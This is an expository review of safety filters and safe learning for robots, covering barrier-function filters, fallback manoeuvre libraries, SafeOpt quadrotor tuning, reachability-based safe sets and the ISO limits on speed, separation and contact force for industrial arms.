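Some tasks require a filter that accounts for the goal. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 had to cross a 25-centimetre gap under a policy that could only walk. With a filter designed only to prevent failure, the robot rarely completed the jump. With a filter that accounted for reaching the far side but not for what followed, it often got across but then failed while landing or steadying itself. The best filter preserved the robot's ability to cross, land and then stay safe. It produced the jump by correcting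 the walking policy's commands, a much larger role than adjusting an occasional bad command.

### Errors in the model

The H1's remaining speed violations are a mild example of what a wrong model can cause. The usual defence is to tighten the barrier condition by an allowance for the expected error. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this for a simulated humanoid whose filter uses a simplified model. Without the filter, the left hand went more than 5 centimetres into the torso and the feet overlapped by more than 3 centimetres. With it, neither collision happened. This is good evidence that a filter with such an allowance can tolerate an inaccurate model, but the comparison was with no filter, so it does not show how much the allowance contributed.

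An allowance for model error reduces performance whenever the model is accurate, and it protects only against errors no larger than the designer assumed. Some quadrotors lose less performance because they improve their models in flight.

### A library of fallback manoeuvres

A filter built on one rescue manoeuvre fails when the surroundings make that manoeuvre useless. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, give the filter a whole set of them, such as stopping, reversing, and swerving in various directions. It works as follows:

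1. The filter simulates every manoeuvre over the next few seconds, in parallel, and records the smallest safety margin along each.
2. It discards those that would break a limit.
3. For each remaining manoeuvre, it treats the smallest margin as h and works out which commands satisfy the barrier condition.
4. It selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest range of permitted commands, and sends the one nearest to the main controller's.

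The robot keeps the selected manoeuvre available but carries it out only if the main controller happens to command something similar. If no manoeuvre passes, the filter uses the one with the largest margin, which may not keep the robot safe.

In the most demanding simulation, a delivery robot crossed a hospital with 50 people walking about. Two or three stretchers came down its corridor at 3 metres per second, filling the usable width. The robot could not safely stop or squeeze past them, and its top speed of 2.85 metres per second was too slow to outrun them, so it had to enter a side room. It reached its goal in 86 of 100 trials, whereas the best filter with a single manoeuvre did so in 14. The comparison is lopsided because that single manoeuvre was to retrace the route, which could hardly work against faster stretchers.

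In the more revealing comparison, the filter used the same library but chose the manoeuvre that changed the current command least. It succeeded in one of 100 trials, because it let the robot continue along the corridor until it was too late to reach a room. A small correction now can leave a robot where no later correction is enough, even though minimal intervention is usually desirable in a filter, as it was in the F-16's ground-avoidance system.

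In a second simulation, a car travelling at 10 metres per second met obstacles on black ice with a quarter of the normal grip. It could detect the ice only after driving onto it. Filters with one manoeuvre failed in 14 to 82% of trials, depending on the method and on whether the manoeuvre was braking or changing lane. The library had no failures. An older filter with several manoeuvres also had none, but it took 494 milliseconds per step, compared with 6 for the library, which is far too slow for a skidding car.

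For a simulated quadrotor among moving obstacles in a warehouse, raising the number of directions in the library from 4 to 64 cut failures from 8% to zero and less than doubled the computing time. A library isn't always necessary, since in another quadrotor test a filter with one manoeuvre succeeded in 99 of 100 trials and the library in all 100. Kim and colleagues also ran the filter on a real quadrotor and a small wheeled rover. The rover, with 50 manoeuvres to choose from, followed waypoints for three minutes among three people walking in a 4-by-3-metre area. An external camera system supplied everyone's position, but a robot in a hospital would have to work out those positions itself.

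The library guarantees lasting safety only if every manoeuvre ends in a state the robot can maintain and the robot's dynamics and surroundings stay as modelled. Otherwise, passing the check shows only that the manoeuvre is safe for the few seconds simulated. Kim and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because a robot that discovers its surroundings as it goes often can't establish the stronger one.

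### Training with the filter switched on

Muraccioli and colleagues added their filter to policies that were already trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two alternatives: keeping the filter on during training, or also rewarding the policy for proposing commands that the filter would accept. If the filter is on during training, the algorithm should credit each outcome to the command the robot executed, since the policy's original command never reached the motors.

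A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing commands that the filter blocks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured the effect in a game between two simulated Go2 robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tried to reach the other's line, and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The filter was trained by reinforcement learning against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. Adding it to four already trained policies raised the share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7 points, and the best won 54% of its games. A policy trained with the filter on won 77% and was about as safe.

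In a second version of the game, with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training did more harm. It lowered the win rates of three of the four policies, in one case from 68% to 46% with no improvement in safety. The policy trained with the filter won 78% of its games but still broke a limit in about 12% of them, because a learned filter only estimates the safe set.

Wu and colleagues then had a real Go2 play ten rounds in each role against a person. The policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven rounds in each role, while the next best policy succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. Another policy never broke a limit when defending, but only because it wandered across the field and let the human score every time. The other policies ran without the filter, so the trials show the value of the whole method but not how much of it comes from training with the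 filter rather than just having one. Ten rounds are also too few to reliably distinguish seven successes from six.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not lower the best performance a policy can reach, a concern among some researchers. A perfect filter never alters a safe command, so it leaves the best safe policy unchanged. Real filters, however, block some safe commands. For example, the filter with α = 2 slows a robot half a metre from the wall, even if its brakes could stop it within five centimetres.

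The more serious problem is that a policy can come to rely on the filter, because training doesn't teach it to avoid mistakes that are always corrected without penalty. Yang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each policy in 1,000 new layouts. A policy trained with the filter reached the goal 98.8% of the time with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. One trained with no protection reached it 51.4% of the time, so training with the filter had left the policy worse at avoiding obstacles by itself. Phan and colleagues' pendulum and Yun and colleagues' quadrotor depended on their protective layers in the same way.

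Yang and colleagues therefore deducted reward whenever the filter had to act, with one term for how far the command broke the barrier condition and another for how much the filter changed the command. For the command of 1 that the filter cuts to 0.4, the two terms are −0.6 and about −0.76 before weighting. With both the filter and the deduction in training, the policy succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter on and 92.7% with it off. Most of its ability to work without the filter came from the deduction, since a policy trained with the deduction alone reached 91.9%. The benefit of training with the filter was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. The policy trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the deduction alone.

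In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) apply a similar approach to a simulated four-legged robot. Their filter uses a network that predicts whether the robot will still be upright several steps later, because a scuffed foot may cause a fall only after a delay. During training, they penalise the policy for needing correction. Predicting further ahead caught more of these delayed falls, but the longer predictions were harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious.

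Yang and colleagues then removed the filter from a real humanoid, a Unitree G1, partly because noisy measurements make filters hard to run on such robots. The G1 steered round obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed steps 30 centimetres high that a policy trained without the method failed to climb. Muraccioli and colleagues' results suggest that a humanoid can run a filter in real time despite the noise, at least for limits on its own joints. In Yang and colleagues' navigation test, the policy trained to work without a filter failed in 73 of 1,000 layouts without one, but in only 10 with the filter on.

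## Quadrotors that learn in flight without leaving a safe region

A robot that measured its model's errors as it worked could give its safety filter a smaller allowance for them and improve its controller with data from the real machine. But learning means trying untested behaviour, and the first bad trial may wreck the robot. *Conservative adaptation* changes a deployed controller only as far as the evidence shows is safe. Boston Dynamics does this with Spot by testing each new policy before release. Two research groups instead adapted controllers during flight, on quadrotors, which are small drones with four rotors.

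### Predicting the score of an untried setting

Many drones fly using a simple formula with a few adjustable numbers, called *gains*. Tuning them by hand is slow. Experts took several days to tune the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, according to *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025).

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, automated the job for a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with an algorithm called SafeOpt. Their controller tilted the drone according to

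tilt = k₁ × (distance from target) + k₂ × speed,

and the algorithm had to find the best k₁ and k₂. In each trial the drone moved 1 metre sideways, and a formula scored the next five seconds, deducting points for position error, speed, tilt and control effort. The researchers allowed 10,000 combinations of the two gains. Testing them all would take about 14 hours of flying, and some would certainly crash the drone.

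SafeOpt therefore predicts scores with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each untried setting an estimated score and an error band. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores, and a function called the *kernel* specifies how quickly the similarity fades as settings move apart. Suppose that, before any trials, the estimate for every setting is 0 with a standard deviation of s. If one setting then scores exactly y, another setting whose score has a correlation of ρ with it gets

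estimate = ρy, standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²).

ρ is nearly 1 close to the tested setting, where the band is narrow, and falls to nearly 0 far away, where the trial provides almost no information. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a band of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate. SafeOpt may test a setting only if the bottom of that setting's band is at or above a minimum score, the *performance floor*.

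### One round of SafeOpt

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only k₁ varies, the floor is 0, s is 10 and the measurements are exact. With the kernel that Berkenkamp and colleagues chose, gains 0.01 apart have a correlation of 0.95, and gains 0.02 apart have one of 0.85. The drone starts at −0.40, which scores 8. (The scores are invented.)

1. For −0.39 the estimate is 7.6 and the band runs from 1.5 to 13.7. The whole band is above the floor, so SafeOpt may test this setting.
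2. For −0.38 the estimate is 6.8, but the band runs from −3.9 to 17.4. This setting might be the better one, but SafeOpt may not test it yet.
3. The drone flies with −0.39 and scores 11.
4. With both scores, the estimate for −0.38 rises to 12.1 and its band narrows to between 7.4 and 16.7. SafeOpt may now test it.

If −0.39 had scored only 4, the band for −0.38 would have started at −3.6, and SafeOpt would have had to try a different setting. When several settings are allowed, it picks the one with the widest band among those that might be the best or might make new settings available.

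The real drone started with both gains at −0.4, which was stable but slow to settle. SafeOpt first tested settings very close to the start, then spread out to enlarge the allowed region, and finally concentrated on the best part of it. None of the 30 trials scored below the floor, and the final controller was quick and smooth. The same method without the floor would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where it was most uncertain, and that controller is unstable. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, credit the experiment with introducing this kind of safe tuning to robotics. Their review covers 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware, though not all of them used a safety rule.

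The minimum score applies to each trial as a whole. Berkenkamp and colleagues reason that an unstable controller would score badly, so a good score makes stability likely. However, SafeOpt only chooses which controller settings to test, and does not rescue the drone if a trial goes wrong.

### When the error band is wrong

SafeOpt's safety depends on the true score staying inside the band. About 2.3% of normally distributed errors fall below a band of two standard deviations. If the bottom of the band had been exactly at the floor in all 30 of the drone's trials, and the errors were independent, there would have been about an even chance of at least one score below the floor. The band was probably well above the floor in most trials, but two standard deviations is a weak guarantee over many trials.

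The proof of safety uses a wider band. Its width depends on a number called the *RKHS norm*, which is larger when the score can change more sharply from one setting to the next. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaced this band with a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial score function. With the two-standard-deviation band, 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe setting. With the band from the proof and the correct norm, none did. When they set the norm too low, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the algorithm was supposed to limit unsafe runs to about 1%.

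These results show that the guarantee fails if the smoothness assumption is wrong, but they come from one randomly generated function, so they don't estimate the risk for a quadrotor. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to work out the norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. Choosing a very large value to be careful makes the band so wide that no new setting qualifies, so the algorithm gets stuck near its starting point.

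They propose replacing the norm with two numbers that engineers can interpret: L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings, and E, the largest possible measurement error. A new setting is safe if

measured score − E − L × distance ≥ floor.

If −0.40 scores 8, E is 1 and L is 300 points per unit of gain, every setting within 0.023 of −0.40 is safe, including −0.38. If E and L are right, this guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest getting L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. The modified algorithm performed well in their tests, but unlike SafeOpt, it has no proof that it will explore the safe region properly.

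Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm but estimate it from the trials. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the scores so far and uses their norms to set a cautious upper estimate. It also makes separate estimates for different regions, so that one region with sharp changes doesn't force caution everywhere. They used it to tune a controller for a real inverted pendulum. Their proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which is hard to check. The trials that supply the estimate also have to be safe before the estimate is available, a problem Fiedler and colleagues raise about estimating L from data.

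### Settings that SafeOpt never reaches

SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best one overall. If gains near −0.4 and gains near −0.1 are both safe but those in between are not, an algorithm that starts at −0.4 can't extend its allowed region across the gap, so it will never test −0.1, however good that setting is. Fiedler and colleagues mention a later variant with a backup controller that can rescue the robot during a bad trial, which allows the algorithm to test settings beyond the gap.

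The performance floor must be somewhat below the starting controller's score, because otherwise SafeOpt could not declare any neighbouring setting safe. The designer therefore has to accept that some trials may perform worse than the starting controller.

SafeOpt also checks every combination of gains on a grid. With 100 values per gain, the drone's two gains give 10,000 combinations, but six would give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version without a grid for problems with more gains. Where a crash would do little harm, they recommend algorithms that tolerate a few failures, since riskier exploration can find better controllers.

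The best controller gains may change with the weather or the load. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* tests algorithms that run on a Crazyflie's small onboard processor and adjust the quadrotor's gains 500 times a second, in changing wind and with a heavy payload.

### A safe set for the worst disturbance

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) checks the quadrotor's state instead of its settings. Any learning algorithm can control the quadrotor without restriction inside a safe set of states, and a safety controller takes over at the set's boundary.

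They compute the set by a method called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which treats safety as a game. One player controls the motors and tries to keep the quadrotor away from the floor and ceiling. The other controls the disturbance, meaning wind and everything else the model leaves out, and tries to cause a crash. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearest forbidden state, and V(x) the smallest distance the quadrotor would ever have if both sides played perfectly from state x. In simplified form, a computer finds V by setting it equal to l at every point on a grid of states and then repeatedly applying

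V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and [best thrust against the worst disturbance] V(next state)

until the values stop changing. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. The calculation also yields the best thrust for each state, which the safety controller uses.

For a falling quadrotor, the result is close to the cart's braking rule. Suppose full thrust can slow the fall by 5 metres per second squared, and the disturbance can push down with up to 1.5. The deceleration is then at least 3.5, so a quadrotor falling at 2 metres per second needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 metres of height to stop. If flight data show that the disturbance never exceeds 0.5, it needs only 0.44 metres and has more room to learn. But if the disturbance reaches 2.5, it needs 0.8 metres, and a quadrotor that applies full thrust at 0.6 metres still hits the floor at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second and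 a height of 0.3 metres, the quadrotor is outside the safe set under any of these assumptions, and no guarantee applies.

### Learning to fly from free fall

In the first experiment, the quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres in a room 2.8 metres high. Fisac and colleagues started the quadrotor in mid-air with all the weights in its learning controller set to zero, so it immediately fell. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor.

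For a while the two controllers alternated rapidly near the floor. This slowed learning, because the algorithm could learn little about its own commands while the quadrotor wasn't following them. The quadrotor never crashed, and after about 40 seconds it managed to climb. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the target heights, and the safety controller intervened only during steep descents.

The safe set in this experiment was fixed and allowed for a disturbance of up to 1.5 metres per second squared everywhere. In the second experiment, the quadrotor compared its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and used a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance at each height and speed. The 95% error band around that estimate became the new bound on the disturbance, and the computer recalculated the safe set from it.

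The first recalculation of the safe set used only ten seconds of data, took about two seconds and produced a set that was too large. A second check prevented this error from causing a crash. As new measurements arrive, the system updates the probability that the disturbance lies within the bound it relies on. This probability starts at 95% and falls to 83% if the measurements shift the estimate by one standard deviation, or to 48% if they shift it by two. If the probability drops below a threshold the designer chooses, the safety controller takes over, even when the quadrotor is in the middle of the safe set.

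This happened several times in the second experiment and kept the quadrotor away from the floor each time. The safe set had grown too much at first. Recalculating it from 20 seconds of data made it smaller, though still larger than the original cautious set. The quadrotor then resumed its task, with no more interventions of this kind.

### An unexpected fan

The third experiment tested a disturbance that the designers had not specified in advance. A lighter quadrotor followed a gentle up-and-down path, with an assumed disturbance of up to 2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the researchers turned on a fan on the floor, aimed at the quadrotor and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest at low heights.

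Without the second check, the quadrotor flew down into the moving air and hit the floor repeatedly, even though its safety controller was working. With the check on, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. This is strong evidence that the assumptions behind a safe set need to be tested, though it comes from only one kind of disturbance.

The check assesses only the quadrotor's current state, so it does not guarantee that the model will still hold a moment later. A sudden strong gust could cause damage before it appeared in the measurements. A threshold close to 95% causes needless interventions after small surprises, while a low one delays the response to real danger.

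### From a grid to a learned filter

These experiments involved only height and vertical speed, while a separate controller kept the quadrotor level and in place. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, reduced the computation by splitting the problem into smaller ones, starting each update from the previous answer and using finer grids only where necessary. Their updates were at least ten times faster than earlier ones, and they demonstrated the method on a simulated ten-variable quadrotor flying in wind.

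In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to estimate V by trial and error, without a model of the robot. Their filter replaces any command whose estimated safety value is at or below a threshold. In theory the threshold should be zero, but only if the estimate is perfect. For a simulated driving task, they tested a range of values and chose 67.38. The car then had no safety violations and earned more reward than it did with the other methods that had none. They also used a filter trained in simulation to keep a real soft robotic limb within a set region.

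A second difficulty is that the worst-case calculation assumes a disturbance that pushes at full strength forever, which real disturbances rarely do. Suppose the quadrotor is falling at 2 metres per second and gusts can push it down at 4 metres per second squared, but last only 0.2 seconds. Under a constant push, only 1 metre per second squared is left for braking, so the quadrotor needs 2 metres of height to stop. A single gust adds at most 0.8 metres per second to the fall, and the quadrotor can then stop within 0.8 metres.

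In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) measure safety by the total effort a disturbance would need to cause a failure. They train a simulated adversary to make a fallback controller fail with as little effort as possible, then retrain the fallback so that failure takes more effort. In a simulated crowd, filters that assumed a small constant disturbance had too many collisions, and those that assumed a large one made too little progress. The effort-based filter achieved a better trade-off between collisions and progress than any of them.

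So and colleagues also tested the new filter on a real Unitree Go2, which had to visit four waypoints while a Crazyflie drone kept turning towards it at random. In training, the simulated drone had always flown straight. The new filter had the best safety record and brought the robot closest to its last waypoint in 30 seconds, ahead of the constant-disturbance filter. However, the safety proof covers the exact effort value, not the network's estimate of it.

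A learned filter can adapt without risky trials. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), researchers trained a filter in simulation and then adjusted it with 157 recordings of a real Unitree G1 humanoid steered by a person with a remote control. The filter counted anything within 1 metre of an obstacle as unsafe, so the robot could violate the limit in a recording without hitting anything. The robot did not have to explore on its own, but the filter could learn only from situations the operator chose to create.

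### Fine-tuning on the robot itself

*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) returns to trial-and-error learning on the real robot, this time with a neural network that controls a Go2's legs. To limit the learning, a separate recovery policy takes over when the body tilts too far and returns the robot to a steady stance. Training also leaves the original network unchanged and learns only a small correction to each layer.

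Fine-tuning changes a layer's table of weights from W to W + BA, where B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W contains 65,536 weights, while B and A together contain 512. B starts at zero, so the robot begins with the behaviour it learned in simulation. Training only B and A reduced the number of trainable weights by about 99% and fine-tuning time by 46.5%.

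The researchers deliberately started from a fragile policy and counted falls, collisions and similar failures during fine-tuning, averaged over four runs:

| Failures per run | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights trained, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small correction only, with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The paper's text gives 27 instead of 17.5 for jumping. The recovery policy halved the failures in trotting, and restricting the correction removed the rest. In jumping, most of the improvement came from the recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues think the small correction helps because it can't produce the violent, rapidly alternating commands that full retraining sometimes produces.

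The robot can make only small corrections to what it already knows. These were enough to restore a policy that had lost performance in moving from simulation to the real robot, but a badly mistaken policy might need larger ones. The recovery policy also comes from simulation, where the researchers varied the robot's mass, the forces pushing on it and the floor's friction. On a floor with friction outside the simulated range, the robot could fall even with the recovery policy in control.

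## Industrial arms near people: limits on speed, distance and force

A failure of the walking robots' recovery policy usually damages the robot, but a factory arm can kill the person next to it. Manufacturers therefore build the arm's limits into equipment that works regardless of what the task software does.

At first the main protection was a fence. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, in 1981. Urada climbed over the fence around a robot instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. He accidentally started the arm, and it crushed him. His colleagues did not know they could stop the robot by opening the fence. Many factories now also want people and robots to work on the same job, which fences prevent.

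### Limits that do not depend on the task software

Universal Robots, a Danish company, has sold over 100,000 arms designed for use near people. Its *Safety FAQ* describes safety functions that monitor the arm's joint angles, speed, force and momentum, and up to eight virtual planes that mark the edges of its workspace. The hardware has two independent channels that check each other, so a single fault cannot disable a function. Installers can also connect laser scanners or light curtains, which detect anyone who comes close.

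These systems stop the arm in one of three ways, which the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines:

- A *category 0* stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Each joint brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the brakes have to engage at the same moment, because inertia would otherwise keep the joints turning.
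- A *category 1* stop uses the motors to bring the arm to rest along its path, and then cuts the power.
- A *category 2* stop also brings the arm to rest under control, but leaves the power on. The arm holds its position while the safety system checks that it stays still.

On a Universal Robots arm, the emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, and a light curtain or scanner typically triggers a category 2 stop. If the arm exceeds a limit or its safety system has a fault, it makes a category 1 or 0 stop. The safe state in each case is a standstill, which suits a machine bolted to the floor but not a legged robot that falls when it loses power.

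A *performance level* rates how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, which means failing in a way that would stop it working when needed. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists five levels, from a (the lowest) to e. In the figures that Certifico reproduces, level a allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. Level d, which Universal Robots' safety functions meet, covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million hours.

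A million hours is 114 years of continuous running, but failures add up across a fleet. If 100,000 arms each worked 2,000 hours a year, any one safety function at level d would fail dangerously between 20 and 200 times a year across the fleet. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury would also require the arm to exceed the limit that function enforces, with a person nearby, before anyone found the fault.

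ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The older edition generally required safety functions to meet performance level d, a reliability rating, while the newer one sets a minimum level for each function. IBF Solutions reports that very weak robots now usually need only level b. Equipment with a high level will enforce a badly chosen speed limit as reliably as a good one, so the 2025 edition also requires installers to verify the settings and protect them from unauthorised changes.

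Universal Robots' page does not cover learned policies, but its limits apply to the arm's actual motion, so they should work the same way if a neural network on another computer chooses the movements. Under the 2025 edition, such a computer needs explicit permission to command the arm, and an operator can always take back control with the handheld terminal. The company plans to have its arms certified to the new edition by January 2027.

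### How far away a person has to be

One way to protect people is to stop the arm before anyone can reach it, which engineers call *speed and separation monitoring*. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives the minimum distance between person and robot:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z,

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is its stopping distance. C allows for how far someone can reach past a sensor before it detects them, and Z for errors in the measured positions.

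Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then slows steadily to a stop over another 0.3 seconds, and the allowances come to 0.2 metres.

- The person travels 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the arm is at rest.
- The arm travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
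- It then travels ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres while braking.
- With the allowances, the total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

This is the cart's braking rule from the first section, except that the obstacle is a person walking towards the machine. The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance, and the person walks further the longer the arm takes to stop. If the arm brakes equally hard, halving its speed reduces the distance to 0.69 metres, and doubling its speed increases the distance to 2.12 metres. An arm that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working for longer than one that runs at full speed until it has to stop.

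According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 revision moved this formula from ISO/TS 15066, a supplement to the standard, into Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow. Universal Robots' arms have configurable limits on stopping time and stopping distance, which give an installer values for T_s and B.

### Limiting the force of a contact

A person who has to take a part from the robot's gripper cannot stay a metre away from it. *Power and force limiting* instead allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard separates *transient* contact, in which the struck body part can recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot traps it against something. The standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on the onset of pain. These limits are in an annex that is formally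 only informative, but the binding text refers to it and requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts.

To relate force to speed, the standard treats the body as a spring. If the robot delivers energy E to a body part with stiffness K, the force peaks at

F = √(2KE).

For a hand with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, 0.49 joules produces a peak force of about 271 newtons, roughly the weight of a 28 kg object. Energy grows with the square of speed, and peak force grows with the square root of energy, so peak force is proportional to speed. Pressure also depends on the contact area. A force of 100 newtons produces 10 newtons per square centimetre over a 10 cm² pad, but 1,000 over an edge of 0.1 cm².

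Many arms detect a collision from a change in motor current and then stop. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues point out in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) that this is too slow to reduce the initial peak force much, though it limits how hard the arm keeps pressing. The arm must therefore already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or a fence will often remain the better choice for jobs that need higher speeds.

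### A learned policy that may move only if it can stop

Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and their colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have put learned policies inside both kinds of limit. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, began with separation, in simulation. An arm with six joints, mounted on a table, had to reach a target position while an animated person walked up to the table and worked there. Five times a second, the policy chose the joint angles to aim for. Between the policy and the motors was a *shield*, which repeated the following check every 4 milliseconds:

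1. The shield plans the next short step of the movement that the policy has requested, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
2. It calculates the space that the arm would occupy until it stopped, and the space that the person could reach by then if any part of the body could move at up to 2 metres per second.
3. If the arm and the person could not meet, the arm takes the step.
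4. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and takes a step only when it has a verified way to stop afterwards, so it always has a safe option. A person can still walk into it, but only when it is stationary. The shield also lets the arm work closer to people because it checks for safety more often than the policy makes decisions. A person moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres between two decisions, but only 8 millimetres between two checks.

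In the first experiment the targets were random. A policy trained without the shield hit the person in about 20% of runs, while one trained with it never did. Both reached the target in about 65% of runs, so here the shield prevented the collisions without reducing task success, though the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded runs ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

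In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest route to the target. The unshielded policy hit them in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs later on, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded policy learned to go round the person. Every collision ended a training run, so the unshielded policy rarely explored the space beyond the person, whereas the shielded policy could stop and try another movement. Thumm and Althoff also tried training without the shield but with a large penalty for collisions, which did not help. The animated person always performed the same recorded movement, with small changes in position and timing, so the policy may have learned to avoid that movement rather than people in general.

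The guarantee depends on measuring the person's position within a known error and on the person moving no faster than assumed. The 2022 shield assumed a maximum speed of 2 metres per second, while the 2024 version assumes 1.6 and cites the same standard. A sudden lunge could exceed either speed. In the worked example, using the higher figure would increase the separation from 1.09 to 1.25 metres.

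### Fewer emergency stops

A shield that often stops the arm is safe but slow, and the jerky motion is unpleasant to work beside. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a shielded policy triggered the braking manoeuvre in 2.5% of its steps.

The obvious way to reduce stops is to deduct reward for each one. In a simple navigation task, a deduction of 0.01 had no effect, while a deduction of 0.1 made the policy avoid stops above all else, and its task performance collapsed. On the arm's task, an algorithm that instead tried to keep the number of stops within a set limit did not find a policy that both performed well and reduced stops.

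Checking the whole of each action in advance worked. If the action would probably end in a stop, one method replaced it with a random action that passed the check, and another shortened it to the part of the movement that was clear. Both reduced stops to about 0.25% of steps. Random replacement did not lower the arm's performance, and shortening lowered it slightly. The researchers also ran the policies on a real Schunk arm near a person and report smoother movement with fewer stops, but give no counts from those trials.

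Stopping before every contact also rules out some tasks. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) provides eight simulated tasks for training policies behind the shield, two of which involve handing over an object. For these two, the shield slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact. This keeps the contact gentle, but the last 10 centimetres would take 20 seconds at that speed.

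### The cost in cycle time

The 2024 version of the shield limits the arm's energy instead of using one contact speed. It determines which body part the arm could touch and whether the arm could trap it, for example against the table, then slows the arm until its energy is below the limit for that case. To measure how much such limits slow the work, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of a pick-and-place routine the arm would have completed under different rules, given those movements. The last column converts their averages into the time needed for a routine that takes 10 seconds without any limits.

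| Rule for an arm with a blunt tool | Work completed | Time for a 10-second routine |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 147 s |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 26 s |
| Stop at the last safe moment (the earlier shield) | 59.2% | 17 s |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 16 s |
| Limit energy, assuming any contact could trap the person | 82.3% | 12 s |
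| Limit energy, checking whether trapping is possible | 92.6% | 11 s |

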